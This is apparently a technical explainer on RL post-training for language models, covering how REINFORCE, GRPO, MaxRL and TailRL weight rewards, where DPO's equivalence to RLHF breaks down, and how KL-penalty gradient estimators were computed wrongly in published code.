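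A rule with no objective can still be useful. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate future reward, is not generally a gradient either, yet under suitable conditions it converges to a known point with a bounded error. Methods without the outer factor also work well in practice, and the October 2026 revision of Nota and Thomas's paper still lists the reason as an open question. According to the revision, the theorem does not cover updates on a fixed batch of data, as in PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm for RLHF), and the problem disappears in single-step tasks. When a rule has no objective, an engineer can still ask where it settles, as Vojnovic and Yun did for GRPO.

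### Do the differences matter if the best policy is the same?

Davis and Recht play down the differences they found. All three functions rise with t, so if there is only one question, raising any of them means raising t. If there are many questions and the model is flexible enough, all three have the same optimum, a policy that answers every question correctly every time. Davis and Recht compare the choice between REINFORCE and GRPO to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which give similar classifiers when data are plentiful.

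The argument is sound, but it depends on a model that can get everything right and training that continues until it does.

Suppose a model has too little capacity to tell two questions apart, so it gives the same mix of answers to both, although the right answers differ. The first question makes up 60% of the training data. If the model gives the first question's answer with probability p and the second's with probability 1 − p, REINFORCE maximises 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) and drives p to 1. GRPO's function also peaks at p = 1, while the average log-probability of a right answer peaks at p = 0.6. On a single try, the policy with p = 0.6 is right 52% of the time. The policy with p = 1 is right 60% of the time, but it never solves the second question, however many tries it gets.

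Training also stops long before the optimum. Suppose the Canberra model starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the right answer and follows each exact gradient in small steps. If raising that chance to one half takes 8 units of training with the logarithm, it takes about 64 with the arcsine function and over 1,000 with REINFORCE, although all three lead towards the same policy. Sampling reduces the logarithm's advantage. With eight answers per question, most groups at the start contain no right answer, so rejection sampling begins only about eight times as fast as REINFORCE.

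*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tested the effect with MaxRL, which is rejection sampling with a baseline subtracted to reduce noise. On an image-classification task where ordinary supervised training steadily improved the network, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low starting accuracy, while MaxRL with enough samples closely tracked supervised training. In a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 tries per maze beat RLOO, a version of REINFORCE with a baseline, with 128 tries. Zheng (2026) warns in *RL2ML* that comparing objectives at one learning rate can make a longer step look like a better objective, so larger updates might explain part of these gaps. A third experiment, on a fixed set of school mathematics problems, is less open to that objection. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-try accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL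 overtook them at about 30 passes and peaked higher.

Training on many questions creates a further problem because the questions share parameters. Suppose a small change would raise success on an easy question from 90% to 92% and lower success on a hard one from 10% to 9%. REINFORCE makes the change, since 0.02 − 0.01 is positive. GRPO does too, because it weights these two questions equally. Maximising the logarithm of the success rate multiplies the gain by 1.11 and the loss by 10, so the parameters move the opposite way and average success falls.

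*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for training on pass@k, which weights a question by k(1 − t)^(k − 1). For each question, the pass@k gradient points the same way as the pass@1 gradient. But the paper proves that the total gradients over all questions can conflict if the hard questions that gain weight are also the ones where improvement hurts performance on the rest. Its experiments on mathematics and coding illustrate the conflict.

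REINFORCE and GRPO can fail in the opposite direction. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with GRPO and tested each on four mathematics benchmarks. Single-try accuracy rose in all 12 cases, but in 10 of them the trained model did worse than the untrained one when both were given hundreds of tries. For one 7-billion-parameter model on the Minerva benchmark, single-try accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while success within 256 tries (pass@256) fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. The paper attributes the loss to questions the model could already answer, which supplied most of the learning signal and changed the shared parameters in ways that hurt performance on other questions. When the model was trained only on questions where its most likely answer was wrong, and penalised for forgetting its earlier answers, pass@256 reached 71.7% and single-try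 accuracy 30.4%. That run changed both the data and the penalty, so it does not show how much each contributed.

So the shared optimum gives little guidance about a model that will never reach it. Davis and Recht's more modest remark that the best function depends on the context holds up better. Zheng reaches the same view by studying weights of the form 1/t^γ, where γ is now a setting, with 0 giving REINFORCE and 1 giving the logarithm. The best γ depends on how the engineers will score the model, how easily each question's success rate changes, and how noisy the updates are. Raising γ to 2 would give a question answered correctly 10% of the time a weight of 100, but much of that weight would depend on a few lucky samples.

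### Choosing the objective first

Engineers can also choose h first and derive the weights from it. Davis and Recht give a recipe for any smooth h. If s of the other M − 1 answers are right, a right answer's weight exceeds a wrong one's by the slope of h at s/(M − 1). MaxRL started with the logarithm as h and changed one line of standard code, to divide by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation.

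Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to graded rewards. The expected reward is the policy's chance of scoring above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Their objective, TailRL, averages the logarithms of those chances instead, so it gives more weight to scores that the policy rarely reaches.

At each threshold, the answers that clear it share one unit of credit equally, and an answer's weight is its average credit over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Suppose four answers score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of them clear every threshold below 0.5, so each gets a third of the credit for that half of the range, or 0.17. Only the best answer clears the thresholds above 0.5, so it also gets all the credit for the other half, for a total of 0.67. Its weight is therefore four times that of an answer that scores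 0.5, whereas under REINFORCE it would be twice as large.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite slow programs. The reward was the speed-up if the new program was correct and 0 otherwise, so copying the original reliably earned 1. Before training, only 2.1% of the model's attempts were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, with over 98% of programs correct and an average reward just under 1. The model trained with TailRL produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. Its best program out of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, while the best attempts from the GRPO and RLOO models were no faster than the original.

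RLOO's effective objective is expected reward, yet TailRL achieved a higher expected reward by optimising a different function. The derivation described RLOO's objective correctly, but the policy trained with RLOO got stuck before it reached as high an average.

TailRL's advantage depended on good answers being rare. In a maze task, Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied the starting model's chance of finding a shortest path from about 1% to 0.01%. GRPO, RLOO and TailRL all did well from the strongest starting models, but GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the weakest. On a task of clicking the right place on a screen, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on one try, but TailRL matched RLOO's success rate over 1,024 tries with only 4 to 8.

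TailRL weights every threshold equally. Ramasubramanian and colleagues show that using any other positive weights would be equivalent to rescaling the rewards first. Someone training a model to speed up programs therefore still has to decide how much more a fourfold speed-up is worth than a twofold one.

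## Checking the assumptions behind a procedure: learning from preference pairs

Sometimes a proof connects a procedure to its goal, and the engineer has to check whether the proof's assumptions hold for the real system. One example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler way to reach the same optimum as RLHF. DPO trains the policy directly on a fixed set of answer pairs, so unlike RLHF it needs no separate reward model or fresh samples. The argument that the two are equivalent is a few lines long.

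### From the RLHF objective to DPO

Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. In this model, each answer has a hidden reward r, and the share of raters who prefer answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Raters split evenly when the reward gap is 0, 73% prefer w when it is 1, and 88% prefer w when it is 2.

The derivation has five steps:

1. Start from the RLHF optimum, π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.
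2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(y) = β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.
3. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same question. The term β · log Z is the same for both, so it cancels.
4. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. This predicts the share of raters who prefer w from the policy and the reference model alone.
5. Adjust the policy until the predictions fit the comparisons as well as possible.

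The last step amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the pairs:

−log σ( β · log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

The quantity β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the policy's **implicit reward** for an answer. The third step is the useful one because Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody could compute for a language model.

The Canberra model illustrates the equivalence. Its reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2. If 73% of raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" and β is 1, DPO has to raise the log-odds of "Canberra" by 1, from −1.39 to −0.39. This gives a probability of 0.40, the same as the RLHF optimum for a reward gap of 1.

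The first step rests on the assumption that the policy can represent the best of all possible distributions over answers, because that is the distribution the formula gives. The Canberra model can, because one parameter is enough to produce any split between two answers. A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible answers, so it can't set each probability separately. If it can't represent the ideal distribution, even its best parameter setting doesn't satisfy the formula, and the second step no longer recovers the reward.

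### A policy with one parameter and three answers

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which this makes DPO harmful. Three answers have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each answer has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

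Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third answers. The first's reward is higher by 1, so 73% of raters prefer it. The implicit reward gap between them is βθ. With β = 10, DPO fits the comparisons by setting 10θ to about 1, so θ is about 0.1. The policy has learned correctly that the first answer beats the third, but it has also become less likely to give the second.

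| Policy | θ | Probabilities of the three answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 1.97 |
| RLHF optimum for this policy | about −0.05 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 2.02 |
| RLHF optimum if any distribution were possible | none | 0.33, 0.37, 0.30 | 2.07 |

The changes are small because β is large, but DPO goes in the wrong direction. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser would help, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum of the loss. The data also contain no false labels.

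The result depends on the mix of comparisons. With equal numbers of all three, DPO settles at about −0.04, close to the optimum. If the first-and-third comparisons outnumber each of the other two kinds by more than about 3.6 to 1, θ moves the wrong way. Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that DPO finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express, with errors weighted by how often each comparison occurs in the data. If the policy can express the true rewards, the weights don't matter, because a perfect fit is possible.

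RLHF avoids the problem here because its reward model has a separate number for each answer. Given unlimited data, even a small share of comparisons with the second answer is enough to learn that it is best. RLHF then chooses θ by the rewards of the answers the policy would give, regardless of how often raters compared them. The policy can't have a lower average reward than the reference model, because keeping the reference model incurs no penalty. Real reward models can also be too simple or lack data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that the better method depends on the expressiveness of the models, the data available and the misspecification.

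### Giving DPO room to fit the comparisons

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. The offsets help fit the comparisons during training and are then discarded, leaving only the policy. Unrestricted offsets could fit every comparison by themselves, leaving the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the RLHF optimum if added to the true rewards.

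In the three-answer example, changing θ slightly from 0 trades the first answer against the second. An equal bonus for both does not affect whether that trade is worthwhile, so the rule is that their offsets must be equal. This has two consequences:

- The comparison of the second answer with the first has to be fitted by θ alone. The gap is −20θ = 1, so θ = −0.05.
- The comparison of the first answer with the third can use the offsets. The gap is 10θ + δ₁ − δ₃ = 1, so δ₁ − δ₃ = 1.5.

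The remaining gap, between the second and third answers, is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which is correct. All three comparisons now fit exactly, so their proportions no longer matter, and θ ends up near the RLHF optimum. The argument holds only near the reference model, and a large β keeps the policy there. For large networks, AuxDPO also replaces the strict condition on the offsets with a penalty computed batch by batch.

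Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. The base model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead and tested on held-out ones, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They also measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the better answer in a pair. AuxDPO improved this more than DPO did in all 12 combinations of three models, two test sets and two kinds of training data.

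These gains alone don't show that a lack of expressiveness was the cause. A better test is to restrict the policy. When only the last block of the network or a small adapter could be trained, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO, as the theory predicts. But its lead was larger on data unlike the training data, which the theory does not obviously predict, so the offsets may help in another way too.

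It is also unclear how badly the assumption fails in a large model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, expect overparameterised networks to come close to fitting any pattern of preferences in a dataset. Gopalan and colleagues stress that a network still has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of questions and answers. Both can be right, because a network that can fit every preference in the dataset may still be unable to assign arbitrary probabilities to answers outside it.

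### What ranking would a perfect optimiser produce?

We can also check a procedure by working out what it would achieve if it worked perfectly and comparing that with what trained models achieve. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) does this for **ranking accuracy**, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the other one.

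The RLHF optimum provides the ideal. Dividing the formula for answer w by the formula for answer l cancels Z, and under the Bradley–Terry model e^(r(w) − r(l)) equals the odds that a rater prefers w. If α is the share of raters who do, then

π*(w)/π*(l) = [π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

The ideal policy ranks the pair correctly if this ratio is above 1. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the ideal policy ranks correctly.

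Even the ideal policy can keep the reference model's wrong ranking of two responses. Suppose three of four raters prefer w to l, so the odds are 3, but the reference model gives w only a tenth of l's probability. With β = 1, the ratio of w's probability to l's under the ideal policy is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the policy still ranks l higher. With β = 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, so the ratio is about 5,900 and the policy ranks w higher.

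Reference models often favour the wrong answer by far more than a factor of ten, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers have tiny probabilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the preferred reply to a user who has been asking about VPN services is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability for the short reply is 457.6 higher. If raters preferred the advice by 999 to 1, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would reduce that difference by only 69.

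To reduce the effect of length, Chen and colleagues also computed a length-normalised version, which uses the average probability per token. They tested published models on a dataset with four human votes per pair. When the vote was unanimous, they set the losing share to 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. They did not know β for every model, so they computed the ideal for five values from 0.01 to 10:

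| Model | Length-normalised ranking accuracy | Median ideal | Range of ideals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 86–100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 87–100% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 53% | 97% | 87–100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 73–97% |

All four models were barely better than chance. Without length normalisation, they scored 40% to 42%, against median ideal scores of 93% to 99%. The gap may be partly because the ideal assumes training on the true preferences for these pairs, whereas the models had learned from other data, and partly because four votes give only a rough estimate of α.

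A second experiment removes the difference in data. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then measured how the models ranked the training pairs themselves. When the Pythia model's loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the model grew more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

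The loss can fall this way because it measures only the change from the reference model. At the start, the policy equals the reference model and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the wrong answer than for the right one by c, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.31 for c = 10 and 0.007 for c = 50. In the second case, the loss must fall by about 99% before the ranking changes.

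The update also weakens as training proceeds. DPO weights the gradient on each pair by σ(−m), where m is the current implicit reward gap. This weight starts at 0.5, but in the c = 50 case it has dropped to 0.007 by the time the two answers are equally likely. Yang and colleagues argue that pairs get stuck just short of that point.

### Is a wrong ranking a fault in DPO?

Yang and colleagues made a similar calculation for a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy kept the wrong ranking on 45.5% of pairs, far more than Chen and colleagues' results would suggest. The scale of the rewards may explain much of the difference. The average reward gap was 0.02, or 0.20 when divided by β. With a gap of 0.02, the Bradley–Terry model implies that only 50.5% of raters would prefer the better answer. The reference model's log-probability differences had a standard deviation of about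 47, so rewards this small could overturn very few rankings.

From such cases, Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the RLHF optimum ranks every preferred answer first. They acknowledge in their appendix that the algebra of the derivation holds either way, but argue that DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers without limit, while RLHF stops at a finite gap and may still rank the preferred answer lower. But DPO does this only if w wins every comparison in the data, as it does when each pair has a single label. Chen and colleagues prove that if the data reflect the true split among raters, DPO's optimum has the same finite gap as RLHF's.

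Even a perfect RLHF optimiser would therefore not rank every preferred answer above the rejected one. If the goal is to do so, the perfect-optimiser test shows a fault in the objective. Yang and colleagues address it with constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a bonus to the objective for giving the preferred answer more probability than the rejected one.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to difficult requests, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The scores were closer on AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark that can correct for answer length, with CPO at 26.6% and DPO at 25.1%. When Yang and colleagues made the reference model worse by first training it on rejected answers from 20% of the data, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 17.2%. This fits their account that DPO depends on a good reference model, though the evidence comes from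 one family of 8-billion-parameter models.

Whether the ranking matters depends on the goal. Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model could become excellent at classifying other people's answers and still write bad ones. Users see what the model writes, and **win rate**, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's, comes closer to measuring that.

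In Chen and colleagues' runs with Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose while the policy was close to the reference model. As the policy's weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy continued to rise but win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling at that point, so an engineer watching only the loss would have missed the drop in win rate.

Later papers respond to the uncorrected rankings in opposite ways. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) strengthens the updates on wrongly ranked pairs and suppresses them on pairs the model already ranks correctly. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the wrongly ranked pairs less weight, on the grounds that DPO rarely corrects them anyway, and concentrates on the rest. Both papers report better results than DPO on standard benchmarks. If both approaches can improve the answers, correcting the wrongly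 ranked pairs can't be the only way to do it.

More recently, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compared methods that learn from rankings of several answers. All of them brought the models' rankings closer to the target order, and the proposed method, f-RPO, also had the best win rates. But for one of the four models tested, PL-DPO, an extension of DPO to whole rankings, improved the ranking without improving the model's own answers, which won only 48.6% of comparisons against the base model.

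### When preferred answers lose probability

DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely than it was before training, an effect known as **likelihood displacement**. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0.2 and all other answers together 0.6. Training could end at 0.4, 0.04 and 0.56, or at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.89. In both cases the ratio of the preferred answer to the rejected one has risen from 1 to 10, so the DPO loss is the same. But in the second case the model gives the preferred answer half as often as before, and 89% of its answers are ones no rater compared. The other answers dropped out of the loss when Z cancelled in the third step of the derivation.

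In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a second problem, in which the penalty for departing from the reference model covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, then at the optimum of this second problem every answer in the dataset has at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability. Because both problems lead to the same loss, minimising it doesn't ensure that the model solves the one the engineers intended.

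They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on preferred and rejected summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% went on losing it in each of the next three. A judge model compared summaries from the trained model with the starting model's:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
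| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Pipano and colleagues propose an alternative, SquaredPO, which replaces the KL divergence with a measure that penalizes an answer more strongly as its probability falls. Preferred summaries still lost probability, but by less, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling. SquaredPO reduced the decline without producing much improvement. Its win rate stayed within about one point of an even split, and DPO was slightly ahead after one pass. Pipano and colleagues did not tune SquaredPO's settings, so its best performance may be higher.

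The loss permits displacement but does not by itself explain why it happens so often in training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single DPO update on one isolated pair makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as engineers expect. The update also raises the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. In a large dataset, an update on one pair also affects others, so lowering the probability of one pair's rejected answer could also lower that of another pair's preferred answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including limited model capacity and the state of the model before DPO, but finds the most support for the explanation that displacement comes from pairs whose two answers are very similar.

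The lost probability must go to other answers, which may be good or bad. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms by experiment that it goes to answers outside the training data, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that answers to which the model already assigned high probability are especially likely to gain more.

A fall in an answer's probability is therefore not always a mistake. At the RLHF optimum, an answer's probability changes by the factor e^(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's own answers. If a rater chose the better of two poor answers, both should become less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that a comparison doesn't record how good either answer is, so nobody can tell from the comparisons alone whether a fall is good or bad.

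The risk is clearer for mathematics, where most of the answers that could gain probability are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning. Because the DPO loss contains no information about answers outside the pairs, an engineer can check for this problem on such tasks by sampling new answers from the trained model and marking them.

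## Testing a procedure on problems with known answers

Grading a trained model's answers can show that training went wrong, but not which part of the procedure was responsible. An engineer can find out by running the procedure on a problem small enough to solve exactly, by algebra or by listing every case. The engineer then compares the average update with the exact gradient, and the policy at the end of training with the exact optimum. If either pair disagrees, the fault must lie in the derivation or the code, because such a problem rules out a lack of data or a small network as the cause.

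The KL penalty is a good part to test this way because the exact answer is easy to compute for a small model, and because several widely used programs computed the penalty's gradient incorrectly.

### One penalty, four gradients

A language model can give more answers than any computer could list, so engineers estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref) from sampled answers. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed estimators that engineers now call K1, K2 and K3. If u = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled answer y, they are:

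- **K1** = −log u
- **K2** = ½ · (log u)²
- **K3** = u − 1 − log u

Averaged over the policy's own answers, K1 and K3 equal the divergence, while K2 is slightly off. K1 is noisy and can be negative, although the divergence never is. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many engineers prefer it.

Engineers can put the estimate **in the reward** or **in the loss**. In the first case, they subtract it from each answer's reward, and the update rule treats it as a fixed number. In the second, they add it to the function that the software differentiates, so the update follows the slope of the estimate itself. The divergence is an average over answers, so changing the parameters affects it by changing both how often each answer occurs and the estimate attached to each answer. Putting the estimate in the reward accounts only for the change in frequencies, while putting it in the loss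 accounts only for the change in the estimates.

Suppose that a policy gives the first of two outcomes a probability of 0.8, that the reference model gives it 0.5, and that the policy's one parameter is the log-odds of the first outcome. The divergence is 0.193, and its exact slope is 0.8 · 0.2 · log 4, or about 0.222. Training subtracts the penalty, so a positive slope moves the policy back towards the reference model. The estimates need these figures:

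| Quantity | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Slope of the log-probability | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 |
| Slope of K1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Slope of K3 | 0.075 | 1.2 |

For the reward placement, we multiply the estimate by the slope of the log-probability and average over the outcomes. K1 gives 0.8 · 0.470 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.916 · 0.8 = 0.222, which is correct. K3 gives 0.8 · 0.095 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.584 · 0.8 = −0.078. For the loss placement, we average the slope of the estimate. K1 gives 0.8 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.8 = 0, and K3 gives 0.8 · 0.075 + 0.2 · 1.2 = 0.300.

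To test the end point as well, let the first outcome earn a reward of 1 and the second 0, set β to 0.5, and start from the reference model:

| Penalty | Slope when the policy is at 0.8 | Final probability of the first outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.222 | 0.88 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | 0.88 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | approaches 1 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.81 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | approaches 1 |

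K1 in the loss amounts to no penalty. K3 in the loss follows the slope of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), as GRPO's penalty does. K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model. The policy already gives the second outcome too seldom, but K3 penalizes that outcome more than the first, so training makes it even rarer. With this reference model, K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction at every probability except 0.5.

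Two other combinations give the right slope. K2 in the loss gives 0.222, even though its average value, 0.172, is wrong. Putting K3 in both places gives 0.300 − 0.078, which is also 0.222.

### The error in published code

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, traced the mistake of differentiating a KL estimate as a loss to two open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct, to the pseudocode in the papers that introduced and popularised GRPO, and to later papers that borrowed from it. They call it a bug rather than a design choice.

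One test used a problem with 100 possible answers, few enough to compute the exact gradient by summing over them. As the number of samples increased, the error in the correct gradient estimates kept shrinking, but the error from using K1 or K3 in the loss levelled off. Adding samples is a useful way to tell bias from noise because it reduces only the noise.

They then started a policy far from its target and trained it on the penalty alone. With K1 in the loss, the policy drifted further away because its updates were random noise. K3 in the loss brought the policy closer, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, K3 in the loss led to the optimum for the reversed divergence instead of the intended one.

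Tang and Munos also point out that K3's effect in the loss is accidental. K3 is K1 plus the term u − 1, which averages zero and is there only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ doesn't change the estimate's average, but it multiplies the slope in the loss by λ. In the two-outcome example, λ = 2 would double the slope to 0.600, and λ = 0 would remove the penalty. Kezhao Liu makes the related point that an estimator chosen because it measures the divergence accurately may be a poor choice for a loss.

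### Do the small tests predict what happens in language models?

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) combines a known-answer test with full training runs. The test uses a small model that writes a sequence of zeros and ones, where the chance of a one depends on how many ones came before. The exact gradient can be calculated for this model, and the paper compares it with estimates from 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Only K1 in the reward had a consistently low bias, and K3 in the reward had the highest.

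They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, with four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. The results were:

| Penalty | Is the gradient correct? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No, averages zero | Unstable at several strengths |
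| K3 in the loss | No, reversed divergence | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | No, can point away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |

Using K1 in the loss destabilised Llama at three of the four penalty strengths. Although the average update is zero, each sample still changes the parameters. In the two-outcome example, the individual slopes are 0.2 and −0.8. Shah and colleagues suggest that this noise caused the instability. Where training stayed stable, the model performed much as it did with no penalty, as the calculation predicts.

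Shah and colleagues next compared the two stable settings on test questions. The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology questions. K1 in the reward scored higher throughout, by these average relative margins:

| Model | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

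These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 53.1% would count as a 6.2% gain. The two models improved in different areas, so it is hard to say that a correct gradient especially helps with unfamiliar questions.

A further run with Qwen checked whether K1 did better because of its correct gradient or for some other reason. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat using K3 in the loss alone, and it had the best out-of-domain results of all. This suggests that the gradient matters, but the strength of the penalty may account for part of the gap. Weaker penalties gave better scores in these experiments, and K3 in the loss can pull harder than the correct penalty at the same β, as in the two-outcome example (0.300 against 0.222). Shah and colleagues found that models trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model as measured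 by the reversed divergence, though they say this does not directly explain the difference in scores.

Tang and Munos allowed for this by plotting reward against distance from the reference model for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on MATH. Using K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar curves.

### When a biased penalty does no harm

K3 in the loss fails the known-answer test, yet both of Shah and colleagues' models trained stably with it. One reason is that both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the reference model, so both penalties push the policy towards that model. Near the reference model, their gradients are almost equal. If the policy in the two-outcome example were at 0.55 instead of 0.8, the correct slope would be 0.0497 and K3's would be 0.0500. A mismatch found by calculation therefore matters only if training reaches policies where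 the two gradients differ noticeably.

Some training does reach them. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. The models started far apart, and training with K3 in the loss made little progress, whereas the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

Tokens that are rare under the policy can also make training unstable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the company that developed GRPO, explains that K3 in the loss weights a sampled token by roughly the ratio of its probability under the reference model to its probability under the policy. This ratio is at most 2.5 in the two-outcome example, but it has no upper limit in general. A token with a probability of 0.1 under the reference model and 0.0001 under the policy gets a weight of 1,000. According to the report, such updates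 are noisy, and they accumulate over many steps until the model's answers get worse. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes a similar instability in diffusion language models, which do not write text from left to right. The ratio can become far larger in these models because it covers a whole answer instead of one token. K2 in the loss trained stably because it contains the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself.

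Many engineers now avoid the question by leaving the penalty out. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the current documentation for TRL, still gives the K3 formula but lists 0 as the default for β. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

### The corrected estimators

*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects K3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the answer. When the two policies are the same, this ratio equals 1, so the estimate keeps its value. But the ratio's slope is not zero, because changing the parameters changes only the current policy. By the product rule, the missing reward part (−0.078) is added to the loss part (0.300), giving the correct total of 0.222. TRL offers this correction as an option.

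Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, collected and extended such fixes. They write r for the ratio of the policy's probability to a frozen copy of the same probability, so r always equals 1 but still has a slope. For a single token in the loss, they propose:

- K3++, which is r · K3. Its value and slope are both correct for KL(π ‖ π_ref).
- K4, which is r times a frozen copy of K1. It is simpler and equally correct.
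- K5, which is a frozen copy of u times log u, plus log r. Its value and slope are both correct for the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

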